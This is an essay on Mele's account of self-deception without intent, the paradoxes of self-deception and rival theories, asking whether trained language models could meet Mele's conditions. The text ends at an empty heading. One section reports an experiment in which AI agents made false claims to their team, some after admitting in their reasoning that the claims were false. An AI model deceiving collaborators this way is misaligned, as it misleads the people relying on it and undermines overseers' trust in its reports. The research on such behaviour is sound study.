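# Self-deception without intent: can trained language models meet Mele's conditions?

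## What self-deception is, and the two paradoxes it seems to create

Self-deception is forming or keeping a false belief despite contrary evidence, under the influence of a desire or emotion. Philosophers agree on little beyond that, and even the definition and the standard examples are in dispute, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006). Books on the topic date back to at least 1614, the date of Daniel Dyke's *The Mystery of Selfe-Deceiuing*.

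In *Real self-deception* (1997), the philosopher Alfred Mele works from ordinary cases. In one, Sam has believed for years that his wife, Sally, would never have an affair, and for most of that time his evidence was good. She plainly adored him, showed no interest in other men and condemned extramarital sex. Lately she has been coming home late about two nights a week, and she often finds excuses to go out alone after dinner. A close friend tells Sam that she has been to a theatre and a lounge with a Mr Jones. Sam goes on believing, falsely, that she is faithful.

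Mele describes how Sam might do this. Sam might reason that if Sally were having an affair with Jones, she would hide it, and so treat their public evenings together as evidence that she is faithful. He might ask her for an explanation, or suggest a harmless one for her to confirm. He may even set out to investigate fairly but, because he wants her to be faithful, find obscure evidence that she is and miss obvious evidence that she isn't.

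Sam believes the welcome falsehood p (Sally is faithful) and tells it to his friends, although he has evidence that should have stopped him believing it. This differs from both lying and honest error. If he privately believed the unwelcome truth, not-p, he would be lying to his friends and would have no false belief of his own. If Sally had hidden the affair so well that everything he knew pointed to p, he would be honestly mistaken.

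*Self-Deception* (Van Leeuwen, 2013) uses a politician called Jeff for the same purpose. Jeff attacks an opponent for promoting measures that he says will damage public schools, though they would probably help. He may have believed a credible-looking report that his campaign manager handed him just before the debate. He may know the truth and be lying. Or he may have wanted something to attack his opponent with, and that desire led him to believe the charge. Jeff says the same false sentence in each case, so to tell the cases apart, a listener would have to know what Jeff believed as he spoke and how he came to believe it. Van Leeuwen also distinguishes self-deception from wishful thinking. A wishful thinker believes what he would like to be true, but typically without compelling evidence against it, whereas Sam has plenty of such evidence.

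### The traditional model

The word "self-deception" suggests that self-deceivers do to themselves what deceivers do to other people. In ordinary deception, a person A intentionally gets another person B to believe p, while A knows or correctly believes not-p. The traditional model of self-deception puts one person in both roles. Hilpinen traces much of the recent debate to Jean-Paul Sartre's discussion of "bad faith", which Sartre described as lying to oneself. Sartre saw that this description raises a problem, because a lie needs one party who has the truth and another who lacks it, and in bad faith both parties share a single consciousness.

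The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two attractions of this model. The model separates self-deception from mere error, since on this view Sam's false belief is his own doing rather than an accident. It also makes sense of why people hold self-deceivers responsible for what they believe.

Mele finds two assumptions behind the model, which its adherents usually treat as true by definition:

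1. A deceives B into believing p only if A knows, or at least correctly believes, not-p, and causes B to believe p. (A and B may be the same person.)
2. Deceiving is something people do intentionally. Nobody deceives by accident.

A seller who winds back a car's odometer and swears to the mileage satisfies both assumptions. But they can be challenged as definitions even when one person deceives another. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) briefly surveys the philosophy, including writers who insist that deception must be intentional and others who think a person can deceive without believing that what they convey is false. The assumptions cause more serious trouble for self-deception, because each leads to a paradox.

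### The static paradox

The first assumption produces a puzzle about Sam's state of mind at a single moment. Step by step:

1. Sam deceives himself into believing p.
2. By the first assumption, he knows or correctly believes not-p, and he causes himself to believe p.
3. He still believes not-p when he comes to believe p, so at some time he believes both.
4. Nobody can believe both p and not-p at the same time.
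5. So self-deception requires a state of mind that nobody can be in.

The dual-belief requirement is the claim that a self-deceiver must believe p and also believe not-p. But the assumption about deceiving yields only line 2. Lines 3 and 4 are extra premises, and both are open to question.

In *Self-Deception Unmasked*, Mele (2000) argues against line 3 with an example. Someone who is confident of not-p writes a letter asserting p, as a lie, and posts it. By the time the letter arrives, the writer has come to believe p. If the reader believes the letter, the lie has succeeded in the way the first assumption describes, but there was no time at which the writer believed not-p and the reader believed p.

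A defender of the paradox can reply that letters like this are unusual, and that self-deception copies typical deception, in which the two beliefs do overlap in time. But in typical deception there is also a time when the deceiver lacks the belief that p and the victim has it. If self-deception copied this too, Sam, as both deceiver and victim, would both have and lack the belief that p at once. That is worse than Sam having contradictory beliefs, because the description of Sam would contradict itself.

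Line 4 depends on what believing involves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* reports the philosopher Donald Davidson's distinction between holding two beliefs, p and not-p, and believing the single proposition "p and not-p". Believing the single proposition looks impossible for anyone who understands it. But a person might hold the two beliefs without ever putting them together, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the paradox for someone who believes both consciously and at the same time.

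A self-deceiver may not be able to keep the two beliefs apart. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on the traditional model, a person usually produces the welcome belief because they recognize the unwelcome truth. If Sam's belief that Sally is unfaithful starts the process, that belief can hardly be inactive or inaccessible to him.

Line 4 also has a numerical version. For readers who think in degrees of belief, Mele treats "believes p" as shorthand for believing p to a degree above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. If Sam's degrees of belief follow the laws of probability, his degrees for p and for not-p add up to 1, so they cannot both exceed 0.5. Line 4 therefore holds for any believer whose degrees of belief are coherent in this way, but whether a given believer's are coherent is a separate question.

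### The dynamic paradox

The second assumption makes trouble for the process by which Sam gets from the evidence to his belief:

1. Sam deceives himself into believing p.
2. By the second assumption, he does this intentionally.
3. Anyone who does something intentionally knows that he is doing it.
4. So Sam knows that he is getting himself to believe something false.
5. A plan to deceive fails if the victim knows the plan.
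6. Sam is the victim, so his plan fails.

Line 3 is the most important extra premise. Van Leeuwen states it more cautiously, saying that people usually have access to their own intentions. This version allows for Sam to have an intention without being aware of it, and a defender of the traditional model will want to rely on that possibility.

Mele illustrates the problem with someone who wants to believe that he is a good driver. He ignores the signs that he drives badly and looks for signs of skill, instead of improving his driving. If he knows he is doing this, he should also see that the evidence he has collected is worthless, and he won't form the belief he wanted. The natural reply is that he makes the effort unconsciously. Mele does not rule that out, but thinks the case for unconscious efforts depends on what other explanations are available.

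Explaining self-deception without intention creates its own problem. Deceivers normally succeed because they have a strategy and carry it out. Sam's reasoning about Jones, his questions to Sally and his lopsided investigation all favour the same conclusion, as one would expect if he were following a plan. Anyone who denies that he has a plan must explain this pattern some other way, and Mele accepts that as a fair demand on his own position.

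The two paradoxes need separate answers. A man who had forgotten not-p by the time he believed p would escape the static paradox, but he would still face the dynamic paradox if he had needed a plan to deceive himself. A minority of philosophers conclude from the paradoxes that self-deception, strictly speaking, is impossible. Most think people like Sam are too common for that to be true, so they look for the faulty premise. Mele rejects both assumptions about deceiving, while others keep them and propose that the mind is divided, so that one part can deceive another.

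The choice depends partly on whether one starts from cases or from a definition of "deceive". Mele observes that someone who starts from cases like Sam's can leave open whether self-deceivers have contradictory beliefs or intend to deceive themselves. Someone who starts from a definition has already answered those questions before considering any case.

### Language models, activations and probes

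Sam has a belief, a desire and some evidence, but it is controversial whether a language model has beliefs or desires. A model does take in evidence and produce conclusions, and researchers can examine what happens in between more closely than they can in Sam.

A language model is a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, that produces text. Developers first train it to predict how passages of text continue. The network assigns probabilities to what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, to improve the predictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this stage pre-training and puts the number of examples in the billions or trillions. Part of the next stage, post-training, uses rewards. The developers' procedure rewards the model's desirable outputs and penalises the others, and the weights shift so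 that rewarded kinds of output become more likely.

The reward may track human preferences, or it may depend on an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. The answers people prefer are not guaranteed to be true. Both kinds of reward can create a trained-in preference, meaning a lasting tendency to reach some conclusions or outputs rather than others.

When a trained model is given text, it processes the text as numbers, layer by layer, with each layer producing a more abstract representation. The numbers at a given layer are the model's activations. Many current models also write out their reasoning before the final answer, which is known as a chain of thought. The model produces both the reasoning and the answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on what it has already written, so an early sentence in the reasoning can change a later one. However, a chain of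 thought is not a record of the activations and may be a poor guide to them. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that chains of thought do not always reliably indicate a model's final decision.

Researchers look beyond a model's text with probes, which are small classifiers that each read one piece of information from the model's activations. To build a truth probe, for example, they run many true and false statements through the model, record the activations, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. They then test it on new statements. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes how researchers have used probes to look for a model's "beliefs" and for mismatches between those beliefs and its outputs. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) aims to detect motivated reasoning with probes, both before and after the chain of thought. A working probe shows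 that the activations carry the information, but researchers need a further argument to call that information a belief.

A recent experiment shows why these tools might be useful. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a company in which employees leave the division of work to personal AI agents. One employee, Carol, refuses to work with her colleague Bob, but has said so only in private messages. To keep her from working with him, her agent has to claim a different task, a review for which she has privately called herself "substantially underprepared". The agent has instructions to keep private matters private, but the other agents press it for a reason.

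In one run, the agent first conceded in its chain of thought that calling Carol strong for the review "would contradict her self-assessment". It then played down the contradiction and concluded "it's not a lie". Afterwards, it told the whole team that the task was "a real fit".

This happened repeatedly. Of 135 agents that tried to avoid Bob, 41 made false claims, and 20 of those had first acknowledged in their chain of thought that the claim was false. In 18 of the 20, the agent argued its doubt away before posting, and in 12 it ended up treating the false claim as true. The researchers used another language model as a judge to produce those last two counts. Taraz and colleagues define deception by behaviour alone. They grant that this kind of reasoning weakens the case for calling the behaviour deception in the strict philosophical sense, because it is then debatable whether the agent intended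 to deceive or was aware that the claim was false.

As with Jeff, the posted sentence does not settle whether the model lied, made an error or deceived itself. If the model still believed the claim was false when it posted, the post was a lie. If it had weighed the evidence badly, but without any bias towards the convenient answer, the post was an error. If the convenience of the answer distorted how it weighed the evidence until it believed the claim, its position was much like Sam's.

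## Mele's account: false belief from motivated bias, without intent

Mele explains cases like Sam's without assuming that Sam plans to deceive himself or holds a second, contrary belief. He starts with a weaker sense of "deceive" than the traditional model assumes, in which deceiving someone just means causing them to believe something false. Mele once told his son, sincerely but wrongly, that the son's keys were on a desk. In the weaker sense he deceived his son, though he didn't intend to and didn't believe the keys were somewhere else.

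Self-deception takes more than causing oneself to believe a falsehood. Someone who misreads a timetable does that, and nobody would call him self-deceived. On the deflationary account, the difference is that Sam's mistake came from something he wanted.

Mele compares the dispute with one about addiction. A researcher can stop thinking of addiction as a disease without concluding that there are no addicts. Likewise, if the best explanation of Sam's behaviour includes no plan and no contradictory beliefs, Sam is still self-deceived, and the traditional model was a bad theory of his condition.

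### The four conditions

Mele lists four conditions. A person who meets all of them in acquiring a belief that p has entered self-deception:

1. The belief that p is false.
2. A motive biases the person's treatment of data that bear on p, or seem to.
3. This biased treatment causes the person to acquire the belief, and does so in a nondeviant way.
4. The data the person has at the time support not-p better than p.

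The first condition comes from the meaning of "deceived", since nobody is deceived in believing something true. It has no psychological role. If Sally had been faithful all along, despite the late evenings, Sam could have reasoned in the same way and been right by luck. Mele allows that such a case might involve self-deception of some kind, but Sam would not be self-deceived in believing that she is faithful.

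Most of the psychology is in the second condition. "Treatment" of data includes looking for them, attending to them and interpreting them, and the bias has to come from a motive, such as a desire or an emotion. Bias is also a departure from some standard. Mele suggests that the standard could come from an account of how an ideal truth-seeker would test a hypothesis, even if no actual person tests hypotheses that way. Giving a loved one the benefit of the doubt may be a small departure, and Sam's reasoning is a larger one.

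The word "nondeviant" in the third condition excludes cases where bias leads to the belief by a fluke. The philosopher Robert Audi tested it in a commentary printed with Mele's article. Audi imagines wanting to believe that mechanical failure caused an air crash, and so seeking out people who think so. One of them, Eva, actually believes it was a bomb, and her argument convinces him. In fact the cause was mechanical failure, and the evidence as a whole supports that. His belief is false, biased evidence-gathering led to it, and the evidence is against it, but this looks like an ordinary mistake.

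Mele replies that the route from bias to belief is deviant, so the case fails the third condition. He admits that he has not said exactly what makes a route deviant, so a critic could object that he will call a route deviant whenever the result doesn't look like self-deception. Audi's case at least offers an independent reason to call the route deviant, because the bias was towards mechanical failure and it led to the opposite belief.

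A person can meet the fourth condition without noticing which belief the data support. Mele doesn't think this condition is necessary for self-deception. A man might avoid the easily available evidence for not-p so thoroughly that the evidence he has supports p. Mele would still call him self-deceived, because he got that evidence through a biased search. Other philosophers, including Davidson, do require something like the fourth condition. Mele can include it without contradicting himself, because his conditions are meant to be jointly sufficient, and adding one only reduces the number of cases they cover.

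Mele offers the four conditions as sufficient for self-deception, not as a definition of it. He therefore needs only one convincing case that meets all four, without an intention to deceive oneself or contradictory beliefs, to show that self-deception requires neither. A counterexample would have to meet all four conditions without being self-deception, and Audi tried to supply one. Other ways of deceiving oneself don't count against the conditions. Mele accepts, for example, that a forgetful man could deceive himself on purpose by planting a false entry in his own diary.

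Strictly, the conditions do not cover Sam, because they concern acquiring a belief. He acquired his belief years ago on good evidence, and his self-deception lies in keeping it. Mele explains both kinds of case in the same way. He later added two conditions in response to critics. Because the conditions are jointly sufficient, a language model that met all of them would be self-deceived on this account, but failing one would not rule out self-deception.

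An investigator can gather evidence about whether someone meets the conditions, though it may never be conclusive. Mele suggests giving the person's data to impartial people and asking them which conclusion the data support. An investigator could also check how well the person reasons about matters in which they have no stake. If the person reasons well about those matters but badly about p, that is some evidence that a motive is responsible.

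### Four routes from desire to belief

Mele describes four ways that wanting p to be true can help produce the belief that p. He does not claim that the list is complete.

A journal has just rejected Don's article, and he hopes the rejection was a mistake. He reads the referees' comments and decides that they misunderstood a complex point, so their objections don't justify the decision. The objections are in fact sound, as Don sees when he rereads everything a few weeks later in a more impartial mood. This is negative misinterpretation, because Don's desire keeps him from counting the objections as evidence against what he hopes is true, when he would otherwise easily have recognised them as such.

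In positive misinterpretation, the person goes further and counts evidence against p as evidence for it. Sid is fond of Roz, a classmate he often studies with, and wants her to love him. She refuses to go out with him and reminds him that she has a boyfriend. Sid concludes that she is playing hard to get because she wants him to keep pursuing her and prove his love, so each refusal strengthens his belief that she loves him.

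Desire can also affect what a person attends to. Suppose Ann has evidence that her husband is having an affair. She may tell herself that he loves her too much for that, decide that thinking about the evidence is a waste of time, and choose not to think about it. Or she may find the subject so unpleasant that her attention moves elsewhere whenever it comes up. Mele counts both as selective attention, though Ann does only the first intentionally.

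His last example is about gathering evidence. A historian of philosophy hopes that Plato, her favourite philosopher, shared one of her views. She searches the texts for passages that suggest he did, and she consults the commentaries she expects to agree. She may find obscure support and miss obvious evidence on the other side. Mele describes this as hypersensitivity to evidence for the desired conclusion, combined with some blindness to evidence against it.

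The company a person keeps can have the same effect. Mele imagines a boy who would like to be a natural leader but whose peers don't respect him. He spends time with younger teenagers because he finds them more pleasant to be with, and they may worship him. His choice of company then gives him plenty of evidence that he is a leader.

In each example, calling the person biased means that they would have interpreted the same data differently without the desire. Mele supplies this comparison for Don by having him reread the comments later. For most people the comparison is hypothetical, which is one reason psychologists compare groups.

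### How a motive can work through a cold bias

It may seem mysterious that wanting something to be true could change how a person reads the evidence, unless the person was using the desire as a reason. Mele's answer is that people already have tendencies that distort belief without any motive, and a desire can set these off. He gives four examples of cold bias:

- People notice and remember vivid information more than dull information, so it has a disproportionate effect on what they believe. (Mele notes that some psychologists have challenged the research on this.)
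- They judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. English speakers may overestimate how many words begin with "r", compared with words that have "r" in third place, because it is easier to search memory by first letter.
- People testing a hypothesis look for confirming instances more often than disconfirming ones, and recognise them more readily. They do this even with a hypothesis they hold only tentatively.
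- They look for causal explanations of events, and often stick with the first one they think of.

Sid's case shows how a desire could trigger these tendencies. Because he wants Roz to love him, the hypothesis that she does comes to mind easily. Once he considers it, he looks for confirmation, as he would with any hypothesis. The desire also makes favourable data, such as a friendly remark, more vivid to him. Vivid data are easier to recall, so he thinks of the friendly remarks first when he next wonders about Roz. None of this requires Sid to aim at believing that she loves him.

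Howard Rachlin and Marvin Frankel objected, in another commentary on Mele's article, that there are no cold biases. They argued that people attend to vivid information because it is usually important, so this bias has a motive too. But people may have a habit because it is useful, even if no motive is at work on a particular occasion. Someone who overestimates the number of words that begin with "r" doesn't want there to be more of them. Mele's distinction depends only on whether a motive produced the distortion in the particular case.

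### Kunda's caffeine study

The psychologist Ziva Kunda published an experiment in 1987 that Mele considers especially persuasive evidence of motivated bias. She gave 75 female and 86 male undergraduates an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous to women. According to the article, caffeine raised the concentration of a substance called cAMP in the breast and so caused fibrocystic disease, which in its advanced stages was associated with breast cancer. The students then rated, on a six-point scale, how convinced they were that caffeine was linked to the disease and to cAMP.

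Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were significantly less convinced than women who consumed little, and considerably less convinced than the men. Among the men, consumption made much less difference, and the heavy consumers were slightly more convinced than the others. When Kunda described the health risks as fairly modest, the difference between the two groups of women disappeared.

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, presents the comparison with the men as an attempt to deal with an alternative explanation. People who drink a lot of coffee may do so partly because they already think it is harmless, in which case their doubts about the article would come from that earlier belief and not from any wish. But then the men who drank a lot of coffee should have doubted the article as well. Kunda acknowledges that this alternative threatens studies of this kind in general, because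 researchers often select people who already differ in their motives, and these people may also differ in their prior beliefs.

Mele suggests two reasons the threatened women might have been less convinced than the others. They might have looked harder for flaws in the article, or read it less carefully and so been less impressed. He thinks neither explanation requires that the women intended to end up with a particular belief, or that they found the article convincing at first and then talked themselves out of it.

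A later experiment by B. R. Sherman and Kunda, which Kunda describes, supports the first explanation. Participants read a detailed report of a study that found either that caffeine made a serious disease progress faster or that it slowed the disease down. The first conclusion was unwelcome to heavy caffeine consumers and the second to light consumers, and both groups were less persuaded by the conclusion they found unwelcome. They also listed fewer strengths in that study's methods and rated the methods as less sound. They still distinguished the stronger parts of the method from the weaker parts, which suggests that they had read the report closely.

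Kunda concludes that people come to believe what they want only when they can construct a justification that looks reasonable. They search their memories for beliefs and rules that would support the desired conclusion, without realising that the search is one-sided. This fits Mele's account well, since it describes people who are biased but think they are being objective. The need for a justification also limits the bias, so people tend to accept an unwelcome conclusion when the evidence for it is strong enough.

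The caffeine experiment is good evidence that a motive can bias how people treat data, but that is only part of what Mele needs. It does not show that any of the women was self-deceived, because it does not show that any of them had a false belief or that the evidence available to her was against it. A difference between groups also cannot identify which individuals were biased.

Roy Baumeister and Karen Pezza Leith, commenting on Mele's article, think this is typical. Each step in self-deceptive reasoning can be plausible, so the bias becomes visible only when one compares many judgments. Mele cites a survey of a million high-school seniors in which 25% placed themselves in the top 1% for getting along with others. Most of them must have been wrong, though some were probably right.

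### Mele's answers to the two paradoxes

The static paradox depends on the claim that a self-deceiver first believes the truth. Mele thinks that in ordinary cases the person never believes it. Don's biased reading of the referees' comments leads him to believe that they were wrong and also keeps him from believing that they were right, so he never holds both beliefs at once.

Davidson argued that self-deceivers must at least be aware that their evidence supports not-p, since otherwise they would have no reason to treat it in a biased way. Mele thinks this makes self-deception too much like carrying out a plan. Cold biases work without any awareness of where the evidence points, and a desire can trigger them without that awareness. Evidence can be threatening before a person has weighed it. Sam can be upset to hear about Sally's evening at the theatre without first concluding that the case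 against her is stronger than the case for her.

To answer the dynamic paradox, Mele distinguishes three kinds of mental activity that can lead to a biased belief:

1. unintentional activity, as when Ann's attention drifts away from an unpleasant subject;
2. intentional activity, as when she decides not to think about it;
3. intentional activity that the person carries out in order to deceive herself.

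Only the third kind of activity leads to the paradox, because only that kind involves a plan that could fail if the person knew about it. Mele believes ordinary self-deception needs nothing beyond the first two kinds.

Mele's example is Beth, a twelve-year-old whose father died some months ago. She likes to remember playing with him and to look at photographs of them together, but she dislikes remembering how often he left her behind to play ball with her brothers. So she sometimes chooses to dwell on the pleasant memories and the photographs and to turn away from the unpleasant memories. As a result, she comes to believe, falsely and without good reason, that she was the person he loved most. She chose what to focus on for comfort, without intending to give herself a belief.

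A person can do one thing intentionally and thereby do another unintentionally. In Mele's example, a man flips a light switch on purpose and unintentionally starts an electrical fire. Beth could even be fully aware that she was avoiding certain memories without this interfering with her self-deception, because she has no plan to deceive herself that she would need to hide.

Sam's behaviour seemed to require a plan because it was one-sided. On Mele's account, it is one-sided because the same desire influences all of Sam's efforts. Mele is willing to call such behaviour "strategic" in a loose sense, but it can be effective without anybody having designed it. Some of it changes how a person handles data he already has, and some of it controls which data he gets.

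### Wishful thinking

Intentionalists have argued that this account does not clearly distinguish self-deception from wishful thinking. On their view, only the self-deceiver brings about the belief intentionally. Mele replies that if they are deciding how to use the word "self-deception", they are free to do so, but we learn nothing about Sam from their decision. If they are claiming that the word already has this meaning, they need an argument for it.

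Mele can distinguish self-deception from wishful thinking in another way. If wishful thinking stops short of belief, the difference is that self-deception involves belief. If wishful thinking does involve a false belief caused by a motivated bias, the difference may be the one Van Leeuwen draws, that the contrary evidence is stronger in self-deception. Explaining this difference would require an intention only if nobody could believe something against strong evidence without intending to, and Mele's examples of Don and Sid are meant to show that people can.

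Other opponents of the intentionalist account distinguish self-deception from wishful thinking differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Kent Bach and Mark Johnston think self-deceivers, unlike wishful thinkers, recognise the evidence against their belief. Mele requires only that the self-deceiver possess stronger contrary evidence, whether or not he recognises it. Another suggestion is that self-deceivers actively direct their thinking towards the favoured conclusion.

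Mele's way of distinguishing self-deception from wishful thinking fits awkwardly with his claim that the fourth condition isn't necessary. A man whose biased search has left him with evidence that supports p may have no more contrary evidence than a wishful thinker. Classifying him as self-deceived requires considering the evidence he could easily have found as well as the evidence he has. The boundary is therefore a matter of degree, and Mele accepts that the two categories may overlap.

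### Why desire biases belief only some of the time

People want many things to be true and don't come to believe most of them. Critics ask why desire biases belief only in some cases, which is known as the selectivity problem. The philosopher W. J. Talbott raised a version of it in 1995, and Mele illustrates it with Don. While Don was revising his article, he may have wanted it to be ready for publication as much as he later wanted its rejection to be a mistake, and his evidence may have been equally mixed both times. Yet he spent another week looking for objections and improving the prose, and deceived himself only after the rejection. Critics argue that he had an intention the second time that he lacked the first, perhaps one he was unaware of. Talbott thinks an intention to bias one's own thinking in favour of p would be enough, even without an intention to deceive oneself.

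José Luis Bermúdez puts the problem more generally in his commentary on Mele's article. He points out that cold biases are not selective. People are swayed by what comes easily to mind whatever the subject, so the comparison with cold bias cannot explain why motivated bias appears in one situation and not in another. He also describes two people who both believe p, want equally strongly for it to be true and receive the same contrary evidence. One gives up the belief and the other explains the evidence away. Bermúdez thinks the difference is that the second person intends to make himself believe p.

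Mele first replies that the intention needs explaining too. If Don formed an intention on the second occasion but not on the first, something else must also have differed, and that difference might have led directly to the bias, without an intention. For example, Don may have strongly wanted not to submit an unfinished paper, which kept him careful while revising it. After the rejection, he may not have much minded the risk of wrongly thinking the referees unfair.

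Mele draws his error-cost account from psychological work by James Friedrich and others. On this view, people testing a hypothesis mainly try to avoid the mistake that would cost them most, and finding the truth comes second. These costs are subjective, and people need not be conscious of them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Josh, who loves a certain chocolate and wants it to be true that its makers do not exploit farmers. If he wrongly believed that they did, he would give up a pleasure that no other chocolate offers, whereas he would lose very little by wrongly believing that they did not. So he needs much more evidence to believe that they exploit farmers than to believe that they don't. If Josh worked for an organisation that campaigns for fair trade, he would have the same desire, but he would lose credibility if the makers turned out to be exploiting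 farmers, so he would pay more attention to evidence that they are.

A simple calculation shows how costs can matter in this way, though Josh need not perform it. Let *a* be the cost of believing p when p is false, and *b* the cost of believing not-p when p is true. Let P be the probability of p given the evidence. Settling on p then has an expected cost of (1 − P)*a*, and settling on not-p has an expected cost of P*b*. Settling on p has the lower expected cost whenever P is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *b* is four times *a*, as it might be for Josh the chocolate lover, this threshold is 0.2. If *a* is four times *b*, as it might be for Josh the campaigner, it is 0.8. When the evidence gives p a probability of 0.4, only the chocolate lover settles on p.

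The calculation alone doesn't amount to self-deception, because someone could treat the chocolate as untainted for practical purposes while knowing that it is probably tainted, and he would have no false belief. Mele reads belief as a degree above 0.5, so a probability of 0.4 isn't enough. To meet the second condition, that a motive biases Josh's treatment of the data, the expected consequences of error must also affect how he handles the evidence. They might, for instance, make him examine bad news more closely than good news or stop looking once he has found something reassuring.

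An advantage of the account is that it also covers unwelcome beliefs. A jealous husband may come to believe on thin evidence that his wife is unfaithful, although he very much wants her to be faithful. That desire cannot explain his belief. But if he most dreads being made a fool of, then wrongly trusting her is the worse mistake for him, and signs of infidelity will stand out to him. Mele calls such cases "twisted" self-deception and thinks Friedrich's approach is a promising explanation of them.

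To explain selectivity, Talbott also appeals to what people would prefer if p were false. He thinks a self-deceiver would rather believe p whether or not it is true, while a person who wants to be accurate would rather not believe p if it is false. If the self-deceiver can choose between biasing his thinking and leaving it alone, biasing it has the higher expected utility given his preferences, so Talbott expects him to try. Mele is prepared to grant the difference in preferences for the sake of argument, but he denies that people typically face such a choice. Beth did not weigh whether to bias her thinking, and we can explain what she did without supposing that she tried to.

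According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bermúdez replied that the appeal to costs is not enough, because a person can have the desire and the right balance of costs and still not become self-deceived. Mele and Eric Funkhouser answer that nobody should expect a complete explanation of each case, because so many factors affect belief and so little is known about how they combine. Other philosophers want to add emotion to the explanation. They suggest that a person's feelings about the evidence help determine when a desire leads to self-deception, along with how ambiguous the evidence is and how well the person could cope with the truth.

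Appealing to intentions probably does no better. In *Self-deception and the Selectivity Problem* (2013), Jurjako argues that intentionalists face the same difficulty, and that the problem demands too much of any psychological explanation. An intentionalist has to explain why people form the intention to deceive themselves on some occasions and not others, and why it sometimes fails. In *Self-deception and selectivity* (2017), Bermúdez answers that an account of how people form intentions can explain the selectivity, even in ordinary cases.

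In the same reply, Bermúdez directs the selectivity problem at Mele's second and third conditions, which concern the biased treatment of data and its role in causing the belief. But those conditions require only that a desire has biased belief in the case at hand, not that desires always or usually do so. Mele's list could therefore be sufficient for self-deception even if nobody could predict when a desire will have this effect. To refute him, an intentionalist would have to show that a motive never biases belief in the required way unless the person also has an intention. Selectivity alone does not show that, because whether a motive biases belief can depend on circumstances other than the person's intentions.

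## Rival accounts: intention, contradictory beliefs and failed self-knowledge

Besides selectivity, intentionalists can appeal to the traditional model's explanation of error and responsibility. But they then have to explain how a plan to deceive oneself could work. Most do so by separating the deceiver from the deceived, either in time or within the mind.

### Dividing the self by time

The philosophers Roy Sorensen and José Luis Bermúdez have described self-deception that takes a long time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an official who has taken part in something illegal, destroys the records, and creates false diary entries and emails, expecting to forget that she did so. When investigators question her a year later, she has forgotten, and she concludes from the false evidence that she was not involved.

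The official avoids the static paradox because she believes not-p at the beginning and p at the end, and never both at once. She avoids the dynamic paradox because she has forgotten her plan by the time it takes effect. A plan can work even if the person remembers it. An atheist might set out to believe in God because that seems the safest bet. If she succeeds, she can look back on her plan and decide that God used it to lead her to the truth.

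However, these cases are unusual. Don misjudged the referees' comments as he read them, so he had no time to forget a plan to deceive himself. Dividing the self by time shows that intentional self-deception is possible, which Mele already accepts, but it gives no reason to think that Don or Sam deceived himself intentionally.

An intentionalist can also escape the static paradox without dividing the mind. Bermúdez requires only that a person intend to come to believe p, and she could intend this while having no opinion about p. The dynamic paradox is harder to escape. Someone who knows that she adopted a belief for reasons unrelated to the evidence has grounds to distrust it, even if she never thought it was false.

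### Dividing the mind into parts

Donald Davidson thought that a self-deceiver holds two contradictory beliefs at once, and that one helps to produce the other. In a passage quoted in Encyclopedia.com's article on self-deception, he says the motive must come from a belief in the unwelcome truth, and the person must act intending to produce the opposite belief. The action may be as slight as deliberately turning away from evidence.

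The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Nazi official who recognises his part in serious evil and, because of this, deceives himself about it. He must keep believing the truth for the self-deception to continue.

Philosophers who explain self-deception by a divided mind disagree about how divided it must be. Davidson requires only a boundary between the conflicting attitudes. David Pears treats the deceiving part as a separate centre of agency, and Amélie Rorty makes that part more independent still, with its own beliefs, desires and intentions. In each version, the division answers the static paradox by keeping the person from putting the two contradictory beliefs together, and the dynamic paradox by hiding the plan from the part of the mind it is meant to fool.

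If the mind is divided into parts, the self may no longer be deceiving itself. On the traditional model, a single agent is both deceiver and deceived. Krstić (2025), in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, objects that no single agent is both if one part of the mind deceives another.

A second problem concerns responsibility, which was supposed to be a strength of the intentionalist account. Gibson (2020), in *Self-deception as omission*, discusses Neil Levy's argument that if the deceived part is the conscious person, and some other part did the deceiving, then the person is a victim and we should not blame him. Levy is willing to give up the assumption that self-deceivers are generally responsible. Gibson keeps it, and so takes the argument as a reason not to divide the mind into agents.

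Davidson's modest boundary avoids positing extra agents, but someone has to draw it, and Davidson said that drawing it was the irrational step. Gibson asks whether the person draws it on purpose. If so, he seems to need a plan that he must also hide from himself, and the dynamic paradox returns. If not, it is unclear why he is responsible.

Even intentionalists tend to agree that an account of self-deception should not divide the mind in ways that psychology does not otherwise need. Some psychologists have reported that people can pursue goals flexibly without being aware of them, which would make a hidden plan to deceive oneself less unusual. Both that research and its application to self-deception are controversial.

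Robert Lockie, who favours a divided-mind account, objects to Mele's view, and Gibson endorses the objection. Mele's case of Beth works well because she finds photographs of her father with her brothers unpleasant to look at, whatever they show about his preferences. But a letter from a clinic is usually unpleasant only because it might contain bad news about one's health. A person who avoids the letter for that reason seems to be avoiding a conclusion on purpose.

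Mele (2012) argues in *When Are We Self-Deceived?* that aversion to a harmful error can bias people's thinking without their believing that the bias will help them avoid the error. This explains why people notice and interpret evidence in biased ways, but not why someone would deliberately leave a letter unopened. To do that, she needs only to fear what the letter may say, not to believe it already or to intend to give herself a false belief.

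Gibson proposes a different route to self-deception, in which a person forms a belief without any intention and then chooses not to look further. Suppose a medical test often misses a disease the first time but is reliable when repeated. A patient who has the disease gets a negative result and believes she is healthy. She is only misinformed at first, but she becomes self-deceived if she fails to check the test's reliability because she prefers this result. She is responsible for that omission, though she never planned to deceive herself. Gibson presents this as an alternative to Mele's account, but it also fits Sam's case, since he formed his belief innocently and later protected it.

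### People who seem to know the truth

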